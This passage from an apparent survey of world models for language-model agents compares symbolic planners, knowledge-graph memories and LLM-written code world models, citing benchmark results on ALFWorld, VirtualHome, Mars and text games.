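The classical planner Fast Downward reads this file and a domain file written by a human expert, then searches for a plan. Here it finds a 12-action plan that takes the tower apart, placing b3 on b5 along the way, and then stacks b1 on b2 and b4 on b1.

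**PDDL to text.** The language model puts the plan back into English, or the system passes the actions to a robot.

The first step needs a worked example in the prompt. Without one, GPT-4 invented a predicate called "empty" and did not state that b1 was on the table, and the success rate was zero in all seven test domains. With one example, the results on 20 problems per domain were as follows, counting any correct plan, including ones longer than necessary.

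| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Grippers (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15% | 90% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% |

Most of the remaining failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for example, the generated files left out the connections between tiles, so no plan existed. Such an error is visible because the planner fails to find a plan. A mistranslated goal would be harder to notice, because the planner would return a valid plan for the wrong task.

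LLM+P also needs a full description of the starting state, which an agent in an unfamiliar house doesn't have. *Dynamic Planning with a LLM* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2023) adapted the idea to the text version of ALFWorld. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes the goal in PDDL and guesses where the unseen objects might be. The planner finds a plan for each of three guessed worlds, and the agent takes the first action of the shortest plan. When an observation reveals something new, the system updates its record of the world and plans again.

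This agent solved 96% of the tasks. ReAct, which alternates between written reasoning and actions, solved 54% with the same language model. However, when Dagan and colleagues replaced the language model's guesses with random ones, the agent still solved 96%, using about a tenth of the tokens. The language model's guesses only shortened the search from 15.0 actions to 13.2. Its essential contribution was therefore translating the goal into PDDL, which it did usably 97% of the time. Chen and Chen's fixed script showed that ALFWorld requires little planning once a program knows the rules.

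### Getting the rules from the language model

Both systems rely on a hand-written domain file. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write that file. Their prompt contains a description of the domain, a short description of one action, an example from Blocksworld, and the predicates defined so far. GPT-4 returns the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, and explains any new predicate in English. After going through every action, the system repeats the process with the full list of predicates, because an early action may depend on a predicate that only a later one introduces. For instance, GPT-4 might overlook that a cupboard can be closed until it has written the rule for opening furniture.

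GPT-4 then corrects the draft using two sources of feedback. VAL reports syntax errors, and a person who need not know PDDL reads an English version of the rules and comments on it in English, for example to say that food can't be picked up after the robot has mashed it.

In experiments run in May 2023, Guan and colleagues counted 53 errors in GPT-4's rules for 22 household actions, 2 in its rules for 6 logistics actions, and 4 in its rules for 13 Tyreworld actions. Only 3 of the 59 were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual. A typical factual error was a rule for picking up an object that did not check whether anything was stacked on top of it. GPT-4 fixed all 56 after 59 messages of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than 350 errors and introduced new ones while trying to correct them.

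With the corrected rules they compared three ways of planning, on 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks:

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 plans, VAL reports errors, up to 8 rounds | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward plans | 95% | 100% |

The last two rows use the same rules, so they bear directly on whether a planner or a language model should find the plan. The planner did far better, and its few failures came from mistranslated goals. GPT-4 often repeated the same plan despite the feedback. A stronger model would probably narrow this gap.

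GPT-4's plans all followed the ordering instructions that Guan and colleagues' predicates could not express, even when the plans failed for other reasons. The classical planner also did some odd things that the rules allow, such as setting a knife down on a toaster. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly object that using language models only as translators limits problems to what PDDL can express and a planner can search, while a loop of critics accepts any constraint that somebody can check. On a travel-planning benchmark with budgets and preferences, their loop raised success to about six times the baseline, although the baseline for GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 0.7%. They also concede that when a classical planner can solve a problem, using one may be orders of magnitude more efficient.

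### SymPlanner: checking each step of a search

A verifier that checks only finished plans cannot catch an early mistake until the plan is complete. *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SymPlanner, which checks each action during planning. At each step, the language model proposes several actions and a symbolic environment executes them. If an action is valid, the environment returns the next state. Otherwise, the system returns the action to the language model with an error message, such as an unmet precondition, and asks for a replacement. It drops the branch after a fixed number of failed attempts. A language model then compares the surviving partial plans in pairs, and the search continues from the best three.

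The SymPlanner experiments used Blocksworld problems whose solutions take from 2 to 12 steps, with 20 problems of each length. SymPlanner solved 54.2% with GPT-4.1, against 25.0% for the best baseline, and 50.0% with GPT-4o, against 17.5%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini it solved 21.6%, so the symbolic environment did not make up for a weak model proposing the actions.

Removing the correction step cut the share of problems GPT-4.1 solved to 20.8%, and removing the pairwise ranking cut it to 27.5%. Removing the symbolic environment cut it only to 46.7%, and the whole drop came from the longest problems. On problems of up to ten steps, GPT-4.1 solved 53 of 100 with the environment and 54 without it. On 12-step problems, it solved 12 of 20 with the environment and 2 without it. This fits the idea that a language model can track a short sequence of changes in words but loses track of a long one,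 though 20 problems is a small sample.

### Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents: building the starting state

All of these systems receive their observations as text. Albinhassan and colleagues start from camera images, and split each task into exploration and planning.

During exploration, a vision-language model looks for the objects that the goal mentions. At each step it proposes facts, such as that the potato is in the fridge, and picks one of a few inspection skills: go to a place, open or close something, look around, or stop. A conventional program tracks what the agent has inspected and decides which facts to accept. It records an object's location only if several viewpoints support the claim or a physical test succeeds, such as picking the object up and putting it back. The model's expectations about kitchens therefore affect where the agent looks but don't count as evidence.

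Exploration produces the starting state, a set of facts like those in the potato table, and a binding that links each name in those facts to a particular object in the simulator. The planning phase uses both, along with the PDDL rules and the goal, but no images. The agent then carries out the finished plan without further feedback.

### The token rule

SymPlanner corrects an invalid action after the language model has written it. Albinhassan and colleagues prevent the model from writing it at all, using constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break a formal specification. Let L(s) be the set of all applicable actions in state s, written out as text, and let u be the part of an action written so far. The allowed next tokens are

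C(s, u) = { v : u followed by v is the beginning of some action in L(s) }

The system sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.

Take the potato task just after the agent has reached the closed fridge, in a room with only a fridge, a microwave and a table. The applicable actions are "open fridge", "go to microwave" and "go to table". If each word is one token, the rule gives:

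| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | open, go |
| open | fridge |
| go | to |
| go to | microwave, table |

Suppose the language model gives "take" a probability of 0.6, "open" 0.3 and "go" 0.1 (invented numbers). Without the rule, it would most likely try to take the potato through the closed door. Under the rule, "take" drops to 0, "open" rises to 0.75 and "go" rises to 0.25. Once the model has written "open fridge", the system applies that action's effects to the state and recomputes L(s), which now contains "take potato from fridge". Unlike the product in Grounded Decoding, the rule blocks an invalid action however high the language model scores it.

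### The guarantee and its conditions

Albinhassan and colleagues prove by induction that every plan written this way is executable under the rules. The empty plan is executable and leaves the agent in the starting state. Suppose the first i actions are executable and lead to state s_i. The token rule restricts the model to actions whose preconditions hold in s_i, so action i + 1 is executable too. The transition formula then gives s_(i+1), and the same argument applies to the next action.

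The proof is about the symbolic model. For the plan to work in the simulator as well, two further conditions must hold:

- **The rules must be sound.** If someone had written the heating rule for a real microwave, the plan would be valid on paper, but ALFWorld would reject the heat command.
- **The visual binding must be correct.** If exploration recorded the potato on the countertop when it was in the fridge, the plan would begin by sending the agent to the wrong place.

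The guarantee doesn't cover the goal, which an executable plan can still miss.

### Searching the executable plans

To reach the goal, the system runs MCTS over the allowed tokens. At each point in the tree it follows the token v with the highest value of

Q(v) + c × p(v) × √N / (1 + N(v))

Here Q(v) is the average result of earlier simulations through v, p(v) is the language model's probability after the token rule, N is the number of visits to this point, N(v) is the number of visits to v, and c sets how much the search explores. At first the language model's probabilities have the most influence on the choice of token. As visits to a token accumulate, the second term shrinks and the simulated results become more important.

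A plan that reaches the goal gets a fixed reward. Any other plan gets −h − λ × length, where h estimates how far its last state is from the goal and λ penalises long plans. The estimate comes from standard planning heuristics, including the remaining plan cost computed by Fast Downward, so the method needs no trained scoring model. With unlimited simulations, the search would almost surely find a solution if its tree contained one, but each task had a limit of 250 seconds.

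### Results on VirtualHome and ALFWorld

The tests covered 200 VirtualHome tasks and the 134 unseen ALFWorld games, with first-person images and no list of admissible actions. Albinhassan and colleagues compared their agent with a direct policy that used the same open models, Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters. The direct policy received the same images and error messages and chose one action at a time.

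| Model | VirtualHome, full system | VirtualHome, direct policy | ALFWorld, full system | ALFWorld, direct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 94.5% | 5.5% | 90.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.5% | 10.0% | 97.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0% | 62.5% | 95.5% | 26.9% |

The smallest model with the full system beat the largest one without it by 32 points in VirtualHome and 63 in ALFWorld. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, as a direct policy, did much better than the open models, with 91.0% in VirtualHome and 50.8% in ALFWorld. Its VirtualHome results did not differ significantly from the 4B agent's.

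Part of the advantage could come from the exploration program, which remembers what the agent has inspected. An ablation, a test that removes parts of a system, separates this effect from the planning by starting every version below with the facts that the full system had collected.

| Planning method | VirtualHome, 27B | ALFWorld, 27B | ALFWorld, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 61.0% | 15.4% | 2.4% |
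| Token rule only | 98.5% | 32.3% | 24.0% |
| MCTS only | 99.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.5% | 90.3% |

In VirtualHome, either the token rule or search was enough for the 27B model, so those tasks provide little evidence about the value of combining them. In ALFWorld, each alone solved under a third of the tasks, and both together solved over 95%. Plans in ALFWorld are longer and involve more objects, so there are more ways for a plan made of valid actions to fail. The token rule keeps impossible plans out of the search, and the search keeps the model from settling on a valid plan that doesn't reach the goal. The 32.3% isn't a fair measure of action checkers in general, because most allow feedback from the environment and this planner had none.

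The ablation has no version in which a classical planner alone solves the same problem, as in LLM+P. Fast Downward already helps score the plans, so it might well find them itself if given the same starting state, rules and goal. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the language model adds during planning, as opposed to exploration.

### Costs and remaining failures

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the full system generated up to 4 times fewer tokens than the same models reasoning at length, and up to 1.5 times fewer than MCTS without the token rule. It typically used four to six images per task, compared with 13 to 34 for the direct policies. Needing fewer images would matter on a physical robot, which has to move to get each new view.

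Most of the remaining failures occurred before planning began. Averaged over the three model sizes, exploration produced an inadequate starting state in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Small, low-contrast objects, such as a fork on a similarly coloured table, caused some of these failures. In others, the agent searched the right part of the room but ran out of steps before finding the target. Only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the agent had a usable starting state, all of them with the 4B model.

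The direct policies failed differently. In ALFWorld, failures caused by actions that the simulator could not carry out fell from 64.9% of tasks with the 4B model to 14.9% with the 27B model. The larger model also repeated a failed request 18.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the smaller one. But it ran out of steps on 44.8% of tasks and declared itself finished too early on another 13.4%.

### Who supplies the rules and the goal

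The main objection to this approach is that someone has to state the rules and the goal formally. Albinhassan and colleagues supply the PDDL rules in advance, and a fixed program derives each goal from the benchmark's own symbolic annotations. A person who asks a robot to warm up leftovers provides neither formal rules nor a formal goal. The same requirement applies to physical tasks. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) verifies plans in an LLM-Modulo loop with a planner that also handles a robot's movements, and notes that this requires a formal definition of the problem.

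Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the work is needed only "once per domain", plus a short exchange with the user for each problem. Nobody has to supervise the planning itself. Language models also reduce the work by drafting rules for an expert to correct. Guan and colleagues add that correcting rules is no harder than correcting plans, since anyone who corrects a plan has to keep the rules in mind anyway, and that each correction carries over to every later task. Goals are easier still, judging by the 97% in ALFWorld.

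Formal checking can apply to whole domains as well as single plans. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes one program meant to solve every problem in a domain, along with a proof of completeness that the proof assistant Lean checks. The prompt still includes a formal description of the domain.

The reply is more convincing when many tasks share the same rules. A household robot with a fixed set of skills could use one corrected file for years. An agent that plays a new game every hour would need new rules each time, and might have to discover them by playing. Guan and colleagues did not test rule discovery or noisy perception, and they assumed that the agent's knowledge of the starting state was complete and correct. A simulator can serve as the critic instead of a PDDL file, but Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write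 the simulator too.

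## The case for knowledge graphs

A robot in a new house, or a player in a new game, starts without the facts that a classical planner needs. Most of the remaining failures in the tests by Albinhassan and colleagues came from collecting these facts. Researchers who favour knowledge graphs think that what an agent mainly lacks is a reliable record of which places exist, what is in them and what depends on what. A language model with such a record can usually choose a sensible action, but without one it falls back on what is typical. *WESE* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a hall that has to clean an apple with soap. The apple is in a drawer in the hall, but language models associate apples with kitchens, so the agent may search the whole kitchen first.

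A knowledge graph represents things and places as nodes, and each triple, such as "key, is in, drawer", links two of them. A program can follow the links from the key to the drawer and from the drawer to the room. A full transcript of the agent's observations contains the same facts, but they are scattered, and outdated facts are mixed with current ones.

### How observations become triples

At every step, the system extracts new triples from the latest observation, then removes old triples that the new ones contradict. The observations below are invented, but the triples follow the format that *AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov et al., 2024) specifies.

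| Observation | Triples added | Triples removed |
|---|---|---|
| "You are in the kitchen. A broom lies on the floor. There is an exit to the east." | kitchen, contains, broom; broom, is on, floor; kitchen, has exit, east | none |
| "You take the broom." | broom, is in, inventory | kitchen, contains, broom; broom, is on, floor |
| "You are in the hall, east of the kitchen. There is a closed locker here." | hall, is east of, kitchen; hall, contains, locker; locker, state, closed | none |

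The graph now holds five triples. Like the transition formula, each update deletes some of the old facts and adds new ones. A planner reads these changes from the action's definition before the action happens, but this system works them out from the observation afterwards, so nobody has to write the rules of the game.

Removing facts is harder than adding them, because an observation such as "You take the broom" doesn't mention the floor or the kitchen where the broom was. One solution, used in AriGraph, is to gather the existing triples about the objects in the observation and ask a language model which of them the new triples replace. Anokhin and colleagues instruct the model to replace a triple only if the new one concerns the same aspect of the same thing, and to keep the old one when in doubt. For example, learning that the brush is in the art class should not remove "brush, used for,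 painting". This caution may leave some stale facts in the graph.

*Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) uses fixed rules instead. Places do not move relative to each other, an object can be in only one place at a time, and a dictionary supplies pairs of contradictory attributes such as open and closed. Given the additions, a program can then find the deletions by itself. The relations must come from a controlled set, because a program cannot easily detect that "lies on" and "is in" both describe a location.

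### Text games: KG-A2C and Worldformer

Knowledge graphs were first used in this field for text adventures, before large language models were good enough to play them. The first problem was the number of possible commands. The game *Zork I* recognises 697 words and needs commands of up to five words, which gives 697⁵, or about 1.64 × 10¹⁴, possible commands at every step. Filling in the game's 237 action templates, which have up to two blanks each, reduces this to 237 × 697², or about 115 million.

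*Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) used a graph to cut the number of possible commands further. Its agent, KG-A2C, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The agent builds a graph from the game's text with an off-the-shelf extraction program and some hand-written rules, then chooses a template and fills its blanks one at a time. A "graph mask" blocks every word that does not name something in the graph. With 20 entities in the graph, at most 237 × 20², or 94,800, commands remain.

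The mask rests on the assumption that a player can't interact with an object it has never seen. Some puzzles break this assumption, so the system also allows random words with a small probability. The mask is much weaker than an action checker, because it lets the agent try to open a locked grating that is in the graph. Even so, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht argue that using the graph both to represent the game state and to limit the words in a command makes it possible to explore such a large set of commands. KG-A2C also used the simulator's valid-action lists during training, and *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) described an agent that trains on such lists without a graph.

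KG-A2C only records changes after they happen, while Ammanabrolu and Riedl's Worldformer predicts them. Worldformer is a transformer with two outputs. Given the current text, graph, valid actions and chosen action, it predicts the triples that the action will add and the commands that will be valid afterwards. Training the two outputs together makes sense because the valid commands depend on the state, which depends on the last command.

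Predicting only the additions makes the task smaller. In the test games an action added 3.4 triples on average, while the complete next graph had 8.7. Ammanabrolu and Riedl trained on 27 games and tested on nine others:

| Method | Triples exactly right | Valid actions exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence model | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| Question-answering model that reads triples from the text | 32.8% | – |
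| Worldformer | 39.2% | 23.2% |

When Worldformer was not limited to predicting additions, it got 29.3% of the triples right. It could sometimes guess the contents of a closed chest, which no system that only extracts facts from the text can do. But an agent could not plan several moves ahead with a model that gets most triples wrong, because each error would feed into the next prediction.

### AriGraph: facts joined to episodes

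Large language models can extract triples from text when prompted. AriGraph, the memory of an agent called Ariadne, has two layers. The semantic layer is the graph of triples. The episodic layer keeps the full text of every observation and links it to the triples extracted from it. For example, the agent can follow the link from the triple (recipe, requires, potato) to the text of the recipe and read how to cook the potato.

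A turn goes as follows:

1. The language model extracts triples from the new observation, and the system deletes outdated triples and adds the new ones.
2. A small text-similarity model finds the triples closest in meaning to the query. The system then repeats the search from the objects in those triples, to a set depth. A search for "grill" can reach "bbq, used for, grilling" although the words differ.
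3. The system scores each past observation by how many of the retrieved triples came from it.
4. The language model reads the retrieved triples and observations, the recent history and the goal, and writes or revises a list of sub-goals.
5. A separate call to the model chooses one action from the list of valid ones and gives a reason.

The score in step 3 is (n / N) × log₂ N, where N is the number of triples extracted from the observation and n is how many of them the search retrieved. An observation with eight triples, four of them retrieved, scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. One with two triples, both retrieved, scores 1 × 1 = 1. An observation with a single triple scores zero, because its text probably adds nothing to the triple.

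Programs can also use the graph without calling the language model. One program finds the shortest route between two known places, so Ariadne has commands such as "go to kitchen" that cover several moves. When the plan calls for exploration, another lists the exits the agent has seen but not used.

Anokhin and colleagues compared types of agent memory in three kinds of game, always using GPT-4 as the language model. In Treasure Hunt, each locker holds a key and a clue to the next one. In Cleaning, the agent returns 11 misplaced items to their proper rooms. In Cooking, it follows a recipe, and any wrong step loses the game. A score of 1 means the agent finished the game.

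| Memory | Treasure Hunt (12 rooms) | Treasure Hunt (16 rooms) | Cooking | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 0.47 | – | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Running summary | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Retrieval of similar past observations | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| AriGraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| AriGraph without episodes | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Ariadne also finished a version of Treasure Hunt with 36 rooms, seven keys and distracting objects in every room. Ariadne's prompts averaged 6,000 tokens per step. The full-history agent's prompts reached 14,000 tokens by step 150, though the summary and retrieval agents used about 4,000.

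These scores average the best three of five attempts, which inflates every method's results and hides how often each one fails. Part of Ariadne's lead comes from the exploration aid. Without it, Ariadne scored 0.87 in both Treasure Hunt and Cooking, still far above the other memories in the table.

The Cleaning column is the best evidence for this view. Objects move constantly in that game, and the agent with the complete history in its prompt scored almost nothing, although it had every fact in the graph. Ariadne did better when Anokhin and colleagues removed old observations, which describe objects in places they have since left. The same change hurt its performance in Cooking, because a recipe does not go out of date.

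Anokhin and colleagues did not measure how accurate the graphs were, because two correct graphs can use different words for the same facts. The quality of the language model clearly matters, though, since replacing GPT-4 with the open model Llama 3 70B lowered the Treasure Hunt score from 1.00 to 0.47.

Ariadne also played *NetHack*, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. One agent saw everything explored so far on the level and scored 675. A second saw only its current room and scored 342. Ariadne also saw only its current room, but its graph recorded what it had already explored, and it scored 593. Each agent had three runs and the scores varied widely, so it is uncertain whether the first agent is better than Ariadne.

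### WESE: a cheap explorer and an expensive user

Ariadne calls a strong model several times per turn. Exploring takes less reasoning than carrying out a task, so WESE uses a different model for each. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, first explores for up to 50 steps and extracts triples from each of the environment's replies. After the environment is reset, WESE picks out the entities that matter for the task, retrieves the triples that link them, and adds them to the prompt of text-davinci-003, a much larger OpenAI model that carries out the task.

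The tests used ReAct and Act, a simpler agent that leaves out the written reasoning. The costs are for OpenAI's model on all 134 ALFWorld games, and the ScienceWorld score is out of 100.

| Agent | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | ScienceWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 43% | $99 | 16.6 |
| Act, small model explores | 63% | $75 | 17.6 |
| Act, large model explores | 67% | $147 | 17.7 |
| ReAct | 57% | $152 | 15.1 |
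| ReAct, small model explores | 72% | $101 | 18.0 |
| ReAct, large model explores | 75% | $182 | 17.1 |

In ALFWorld, the cheap explorer gave most of the benefit of the expensive one. It also made the whole run cheaper than a run without exploration, because the large model wasted fewer steps. The gains were much smaller in ScienceWorld, where an agent has to know how to run an experiment as well as where the equipment is. This difference is to be expected if a graph mainly supplies locations.

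The comparison favours WESE in one respect, because its agent gets up to 50 extra moves in the environment and a plain agent gets none. WESE also has no step that removes outdated triples. This does little harm when the environment resets after exploration, because the graph then describes the state in which the task begins. A robot's surroundings don't reset, so a robot that opened cupboards and moved things while exploring would need to remove the triples it had made outdated.

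### Scene graphs and dependency graphs

For robots, the knowledge graph is usually a scene graph, whose nodes are the rooms, furniture and objects of a building and whose links record what is in, on or next to what. SayPlan (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) uses a 3D scene graph to ground a language model's task plans for a robot and is designed for large environments. Because the graph has layers, a planner can begin with the list of rooms and expand only the relevant ones, so the prompt does not have to include every object in the building. *OntoPlan* (2026) works on the same problem with a scene representation tied to an ontology, which is a fixed vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations they can have.

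Minecraft agents need a record of dependencies more than a map. Mining diamond requires an iron pickaxe, mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, and crafting that requires a table, which is made from wood. Written as triples, these recipes form a dependency graph, which an agent can follow backwards from the goal to something it can collect now. Optimus-1, an agent from 2024, extracts such a graph from its past attempts. *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2024) reports that Optimus-1 completed 47% of Minecraft crafting tasks on average, against 42% for Jarvis-1, which stores successful plans and reuses them. Optimus-1 also has other kinds of memory, so the graph may account for only some of the five-point difference.

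WALL-E learned rules about when actions fail but used no graph. It reached 69% on the same tasks, against 37% for its language model without rules. Its successor added graphs, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of knowledge.

### WALL-E 2.0: graphs combined with rules

The system in Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *WALL-E 2.0*, treats a language model as a rough world model and corrects it where it is wrong. It learns in four stages:

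1. **Compare.** The language model predicts whether each action will succeed. The system checks the predictions against what happened and collects the wrong ones.
2. **Extract.** A language model reads the agent's actual experience and writes down three things: action rules, a knowledge graph of requirements, and a scene graph of where things are.
3. **Translate.** The model turns this knowledge into short Python functions. Each takes a state and an action and returns success or failure, a message and a suggestion.
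4. **Prune.** A program discards functions that make wrong predictions, then keeps the set that corrects the most errors of the language model.

When the agent later proposes an action, the language model predicts the outcome, and the functions override that prediction if their result differs. If the final prediction is failure, the agent receives the message and the suggestion and tries again, up to a limit.

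One of the learned functions encodes the rule that crafting fails unless a table is nearby and the inventory holds the required materials. The rule doesn't name specific materials, so the function looks up the requirements for each item, such as a stone pickaxe, in the knowledge graph. If the game's recipes change, only the graph needs updating.

The scene graph helps prevent actions that the simulator would allow but that would be useless. In ALFWorld, one function rejects "go to" when the agent's hand is empty and the scene graph shows that the destination has been searched and does not contain the target. It then suggests unexplored places.

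Zhou and colleagues describe the method as planning several steps ahead, but in both sets of experiments the system planned only one step ahead. In practice, they tested an action checker with learned rules.

Mars was the harder test. It is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft whose designers alter the rules so that common sense misleads. Building a table may require diamonds, cows may shoot arrows, and eating may damage health. Agents had five episodes to learn. The reward mostly counts achievements, such as making a tool, and the score gives more weight to rare ones.

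| Agent | Average reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4.6 | 5.2% |
| WALL-E (rules only) | 5.1 | 8.3% |
| IfR (rules in plain English, in the prompt) | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| WALL-E 2.0 | 6.7 | 15.3% |
| DreamerV3 (reinforcement learning) | 7.9 | 10.3% |

DreamerV3 trained for a million steps in each world, while WALL-E 2.0 used 5,600. Much of the gain in score came from one type of world, with altered survival rules, where WALL-E 2.0 scored 50.8% and IfR 11.0%. In the three types with exactly two kinds of change, WALL-E 2.0 earned less reward than IfR. Zhou and colleagues say the likely reason is that their rules suit specific mechanisms and miss more general ones.

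WALL-E 2.0 solved 98% of the 134 ALFWorld test games after four rounds of learning. The first WALL-E solved 95%, about four fewer games, and a fixed script can solve all 134.

Without pruning, the average reward in Mars fell to 1.5, below the 3.6 of an agent with no learned knowledge. Even the pruned set was imperfect. One ALFWorld function correctly requires the agent to be at the microwave before heating, but following its suggestion to place the object inside first makes the heat command fail.

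### Facts without effects

One obvious objection to knowledge graphs is that they record the state of the world but not what actions do. The triple "potato, in, fridge" doesn't show that the door must be open before the agent can take the potato, or that taking it fills the agent's hand. An agent therefore can't simulate a plan from the graph alone.

One reply is that the agent can act and then observe the result. That works when mistakes do little harm and the language model already knows how things behave, but it was not enough in the cooking game. Anokhin and colleagues had to put instructions in the first observation, such as that the barbecue is for grilling and the stove for frying, because neither language models nor people could win without them. Ariadne's perfect score in that game depended on rules that people had written in English.

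Crafting makes a better case for knowledge graphs because its rules fit in one. The triple "table, consumes, two wood" encodes both a precondition and an effect. This works because all recipes have the same form, turning some materials into one item. Household actions have no such common form. Heating an object, for example, requires the agent to be at the microwave with the object in its hand, which a link between two nouns expresses poorly.

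WALL-E 2.0 allows a direct comparison, since Zhou and colleagues ran it with each kind of knowledge alone:

| Knowledge | Mars reward | Mars score | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 4.4 | 5.2% | 88% |
| Rules only | 5.1 | 8.3% | 95% |
| Both | 6.7 | 15.3% | 98% |

Rules alone did better than graphs alone, as the objection would predict. But the comparison is not quite fair to graphs, because the graph-only version put them in the prompt, while the rules ran as code. In Mars, combining the two beat either one alone by a wide margin, so the graph contributed something that the rules lacked.

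Triples and rules together make up the symbolic world model of the potato example, with the triples as the state. The graph adds a way to fill in that state from observations without a person deciding beforehand which facts matter. This helps little in ALFWorld, where the kinds of fact that matter are few and known, and Yuan and colleagues needed only four entries. But nobody could draw up such a list in advance for a game with unfamiliar objects and clues written on notes.

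Even WALL-E 2.0 represents only part of what an action does. Its learned functions return success or failure, and the language model must infer the next state from that. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is enough, since a successful crafting action must add the item and use up the materials. They also acknowledge that their rules treat an action that sometimes fails as one that always fails. To test a long plan before acting, an agent would need the complete next state after every step.

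## The case for programs the language model writes

A language model can try to predict the state after each step of a plan, but it tends to lose track in long sequences, as the SymPlanner tests on 12-step Blocksworld problems suggested. Some researchers therefore have it write a program, called a code world model, that computes the next state. They think language models are better at turning rules into code than at applying the rules correctly hundreds of times in a row. The program also gives the same output for the same input, so a developer can find its mistakes by comparing its predictions with recorded experience.

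The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes most model-based agents, in which the language model simulates the world, from those in which it writes a simulation. The finished program runs without calling the language model, so a tree search can simulate thousands of moves with little computation.

### What the program has to contain

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used this set of functions for board and card games:

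| Part of the rules | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | None (the system supplies it) | The position before anyone moves |
| Legal actions | get_legal_actions(state) | A list of every move allowed now |
| Next state | apply_action(state, action) | The position after the move |
| End of game | get_current_player(state) | The player to move, −1 for a chance event such as a dice roll, or −4 if the game is over |
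| Payoff | get_rewards(state) | The reward for each player |

For tic-tac-toe, the state can be a list of nine cells plus the mark of the player to move. The legal moves then take a few lines of Python:

```python
def get_legal_actions(state):
    mark = state["current_player_mark"]
    if mark is None:            # the game is over
        return []
    return [f"{mark}({i // 3},{i % 3})"
            for i, cell in enumerate(state["board"]) if cell is None]
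```

On an empty board this returns nine moves, from x(0,0) to x(2,2). The function replaces the test pre(a) ⊆ s, and apply_action replaces the transition formula. Code can also use loops and arithmetic, which PDDL handles awkwardly. In Connect Four, for example, a disc falls to the lowest empty cell in its column. A short loop finds that cell, while a basic PDDL description would need a separate fact for every pair of neighbouring cells.

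### Write, replay, repair

A language model's first attempt often contains mistakes, so the system tests and repairs it. Lehrach and colleagues did this as follows:

1. The agent plays five complete games with random moves, and the system records every state, action and reward.
2. The system turns each recorded move into unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code gives the expected result.
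3. The language model reads the rules in English, the list of functions and a few of the tests, and writes a first version.
4. The system runs the tests. If one fails, the language model receives the code and the error message in a fresh prompt and writes a new version.
5. As in AutoHarness, the system keeps all the versions in a tree and picks one to repair next.
6. The loop ends when a version passes every test or after 500 calls to the language model.

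Suppose the tic-tac-toe program places the mark correctly but never switches turns. The first recorded move exposes this, because the record has "o" to move next but the program still has "x". The error message contains both values, so it points directly to the faulty line.

A version's transition accuracy is the share of tests it passes. The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to repair next. It draws a random score for each version from that version's probability distribution and repairs the one with the highest score. The distributions favour versions that pass many tests, but a version with few repair attempts also has a good chance of being chosen. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on a program whose basic design is wrong. On games with no hidden information, adding each error to one long conversation worked about as well.

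Some mistakes show up without any recorded games. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, ran 100 random games inside each program and checked properties that any game must have. For example, there must be a legal move whenever the game isn't over, and none once it is. The function for the next state must also return a new state and leave the old one unchanged, because a tree search returns to earlier positions, which would otherwise be corrupted. These checks don't show whether the program implements the right game, so the researchers also had a frontier model write about five short playthroughs from each game's rules and compared the program with those.

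### From one program to hundreds

The repair loop goes back to WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), which represented its knowledge of a simple grid world as one Python program and revised it as the agent collected experience, using Thompson sampling to choose among versions. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "Code World Models" for a similar method that used tree search to decide whether to write new code, improve the existing code or fix a bug.

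A single program becomes harder to find as the world gets more complicated, because one change can break rules that already worked. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the model into hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. In a video game, one program might encode that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of −2. The programs' predictions combine as a weighted product:

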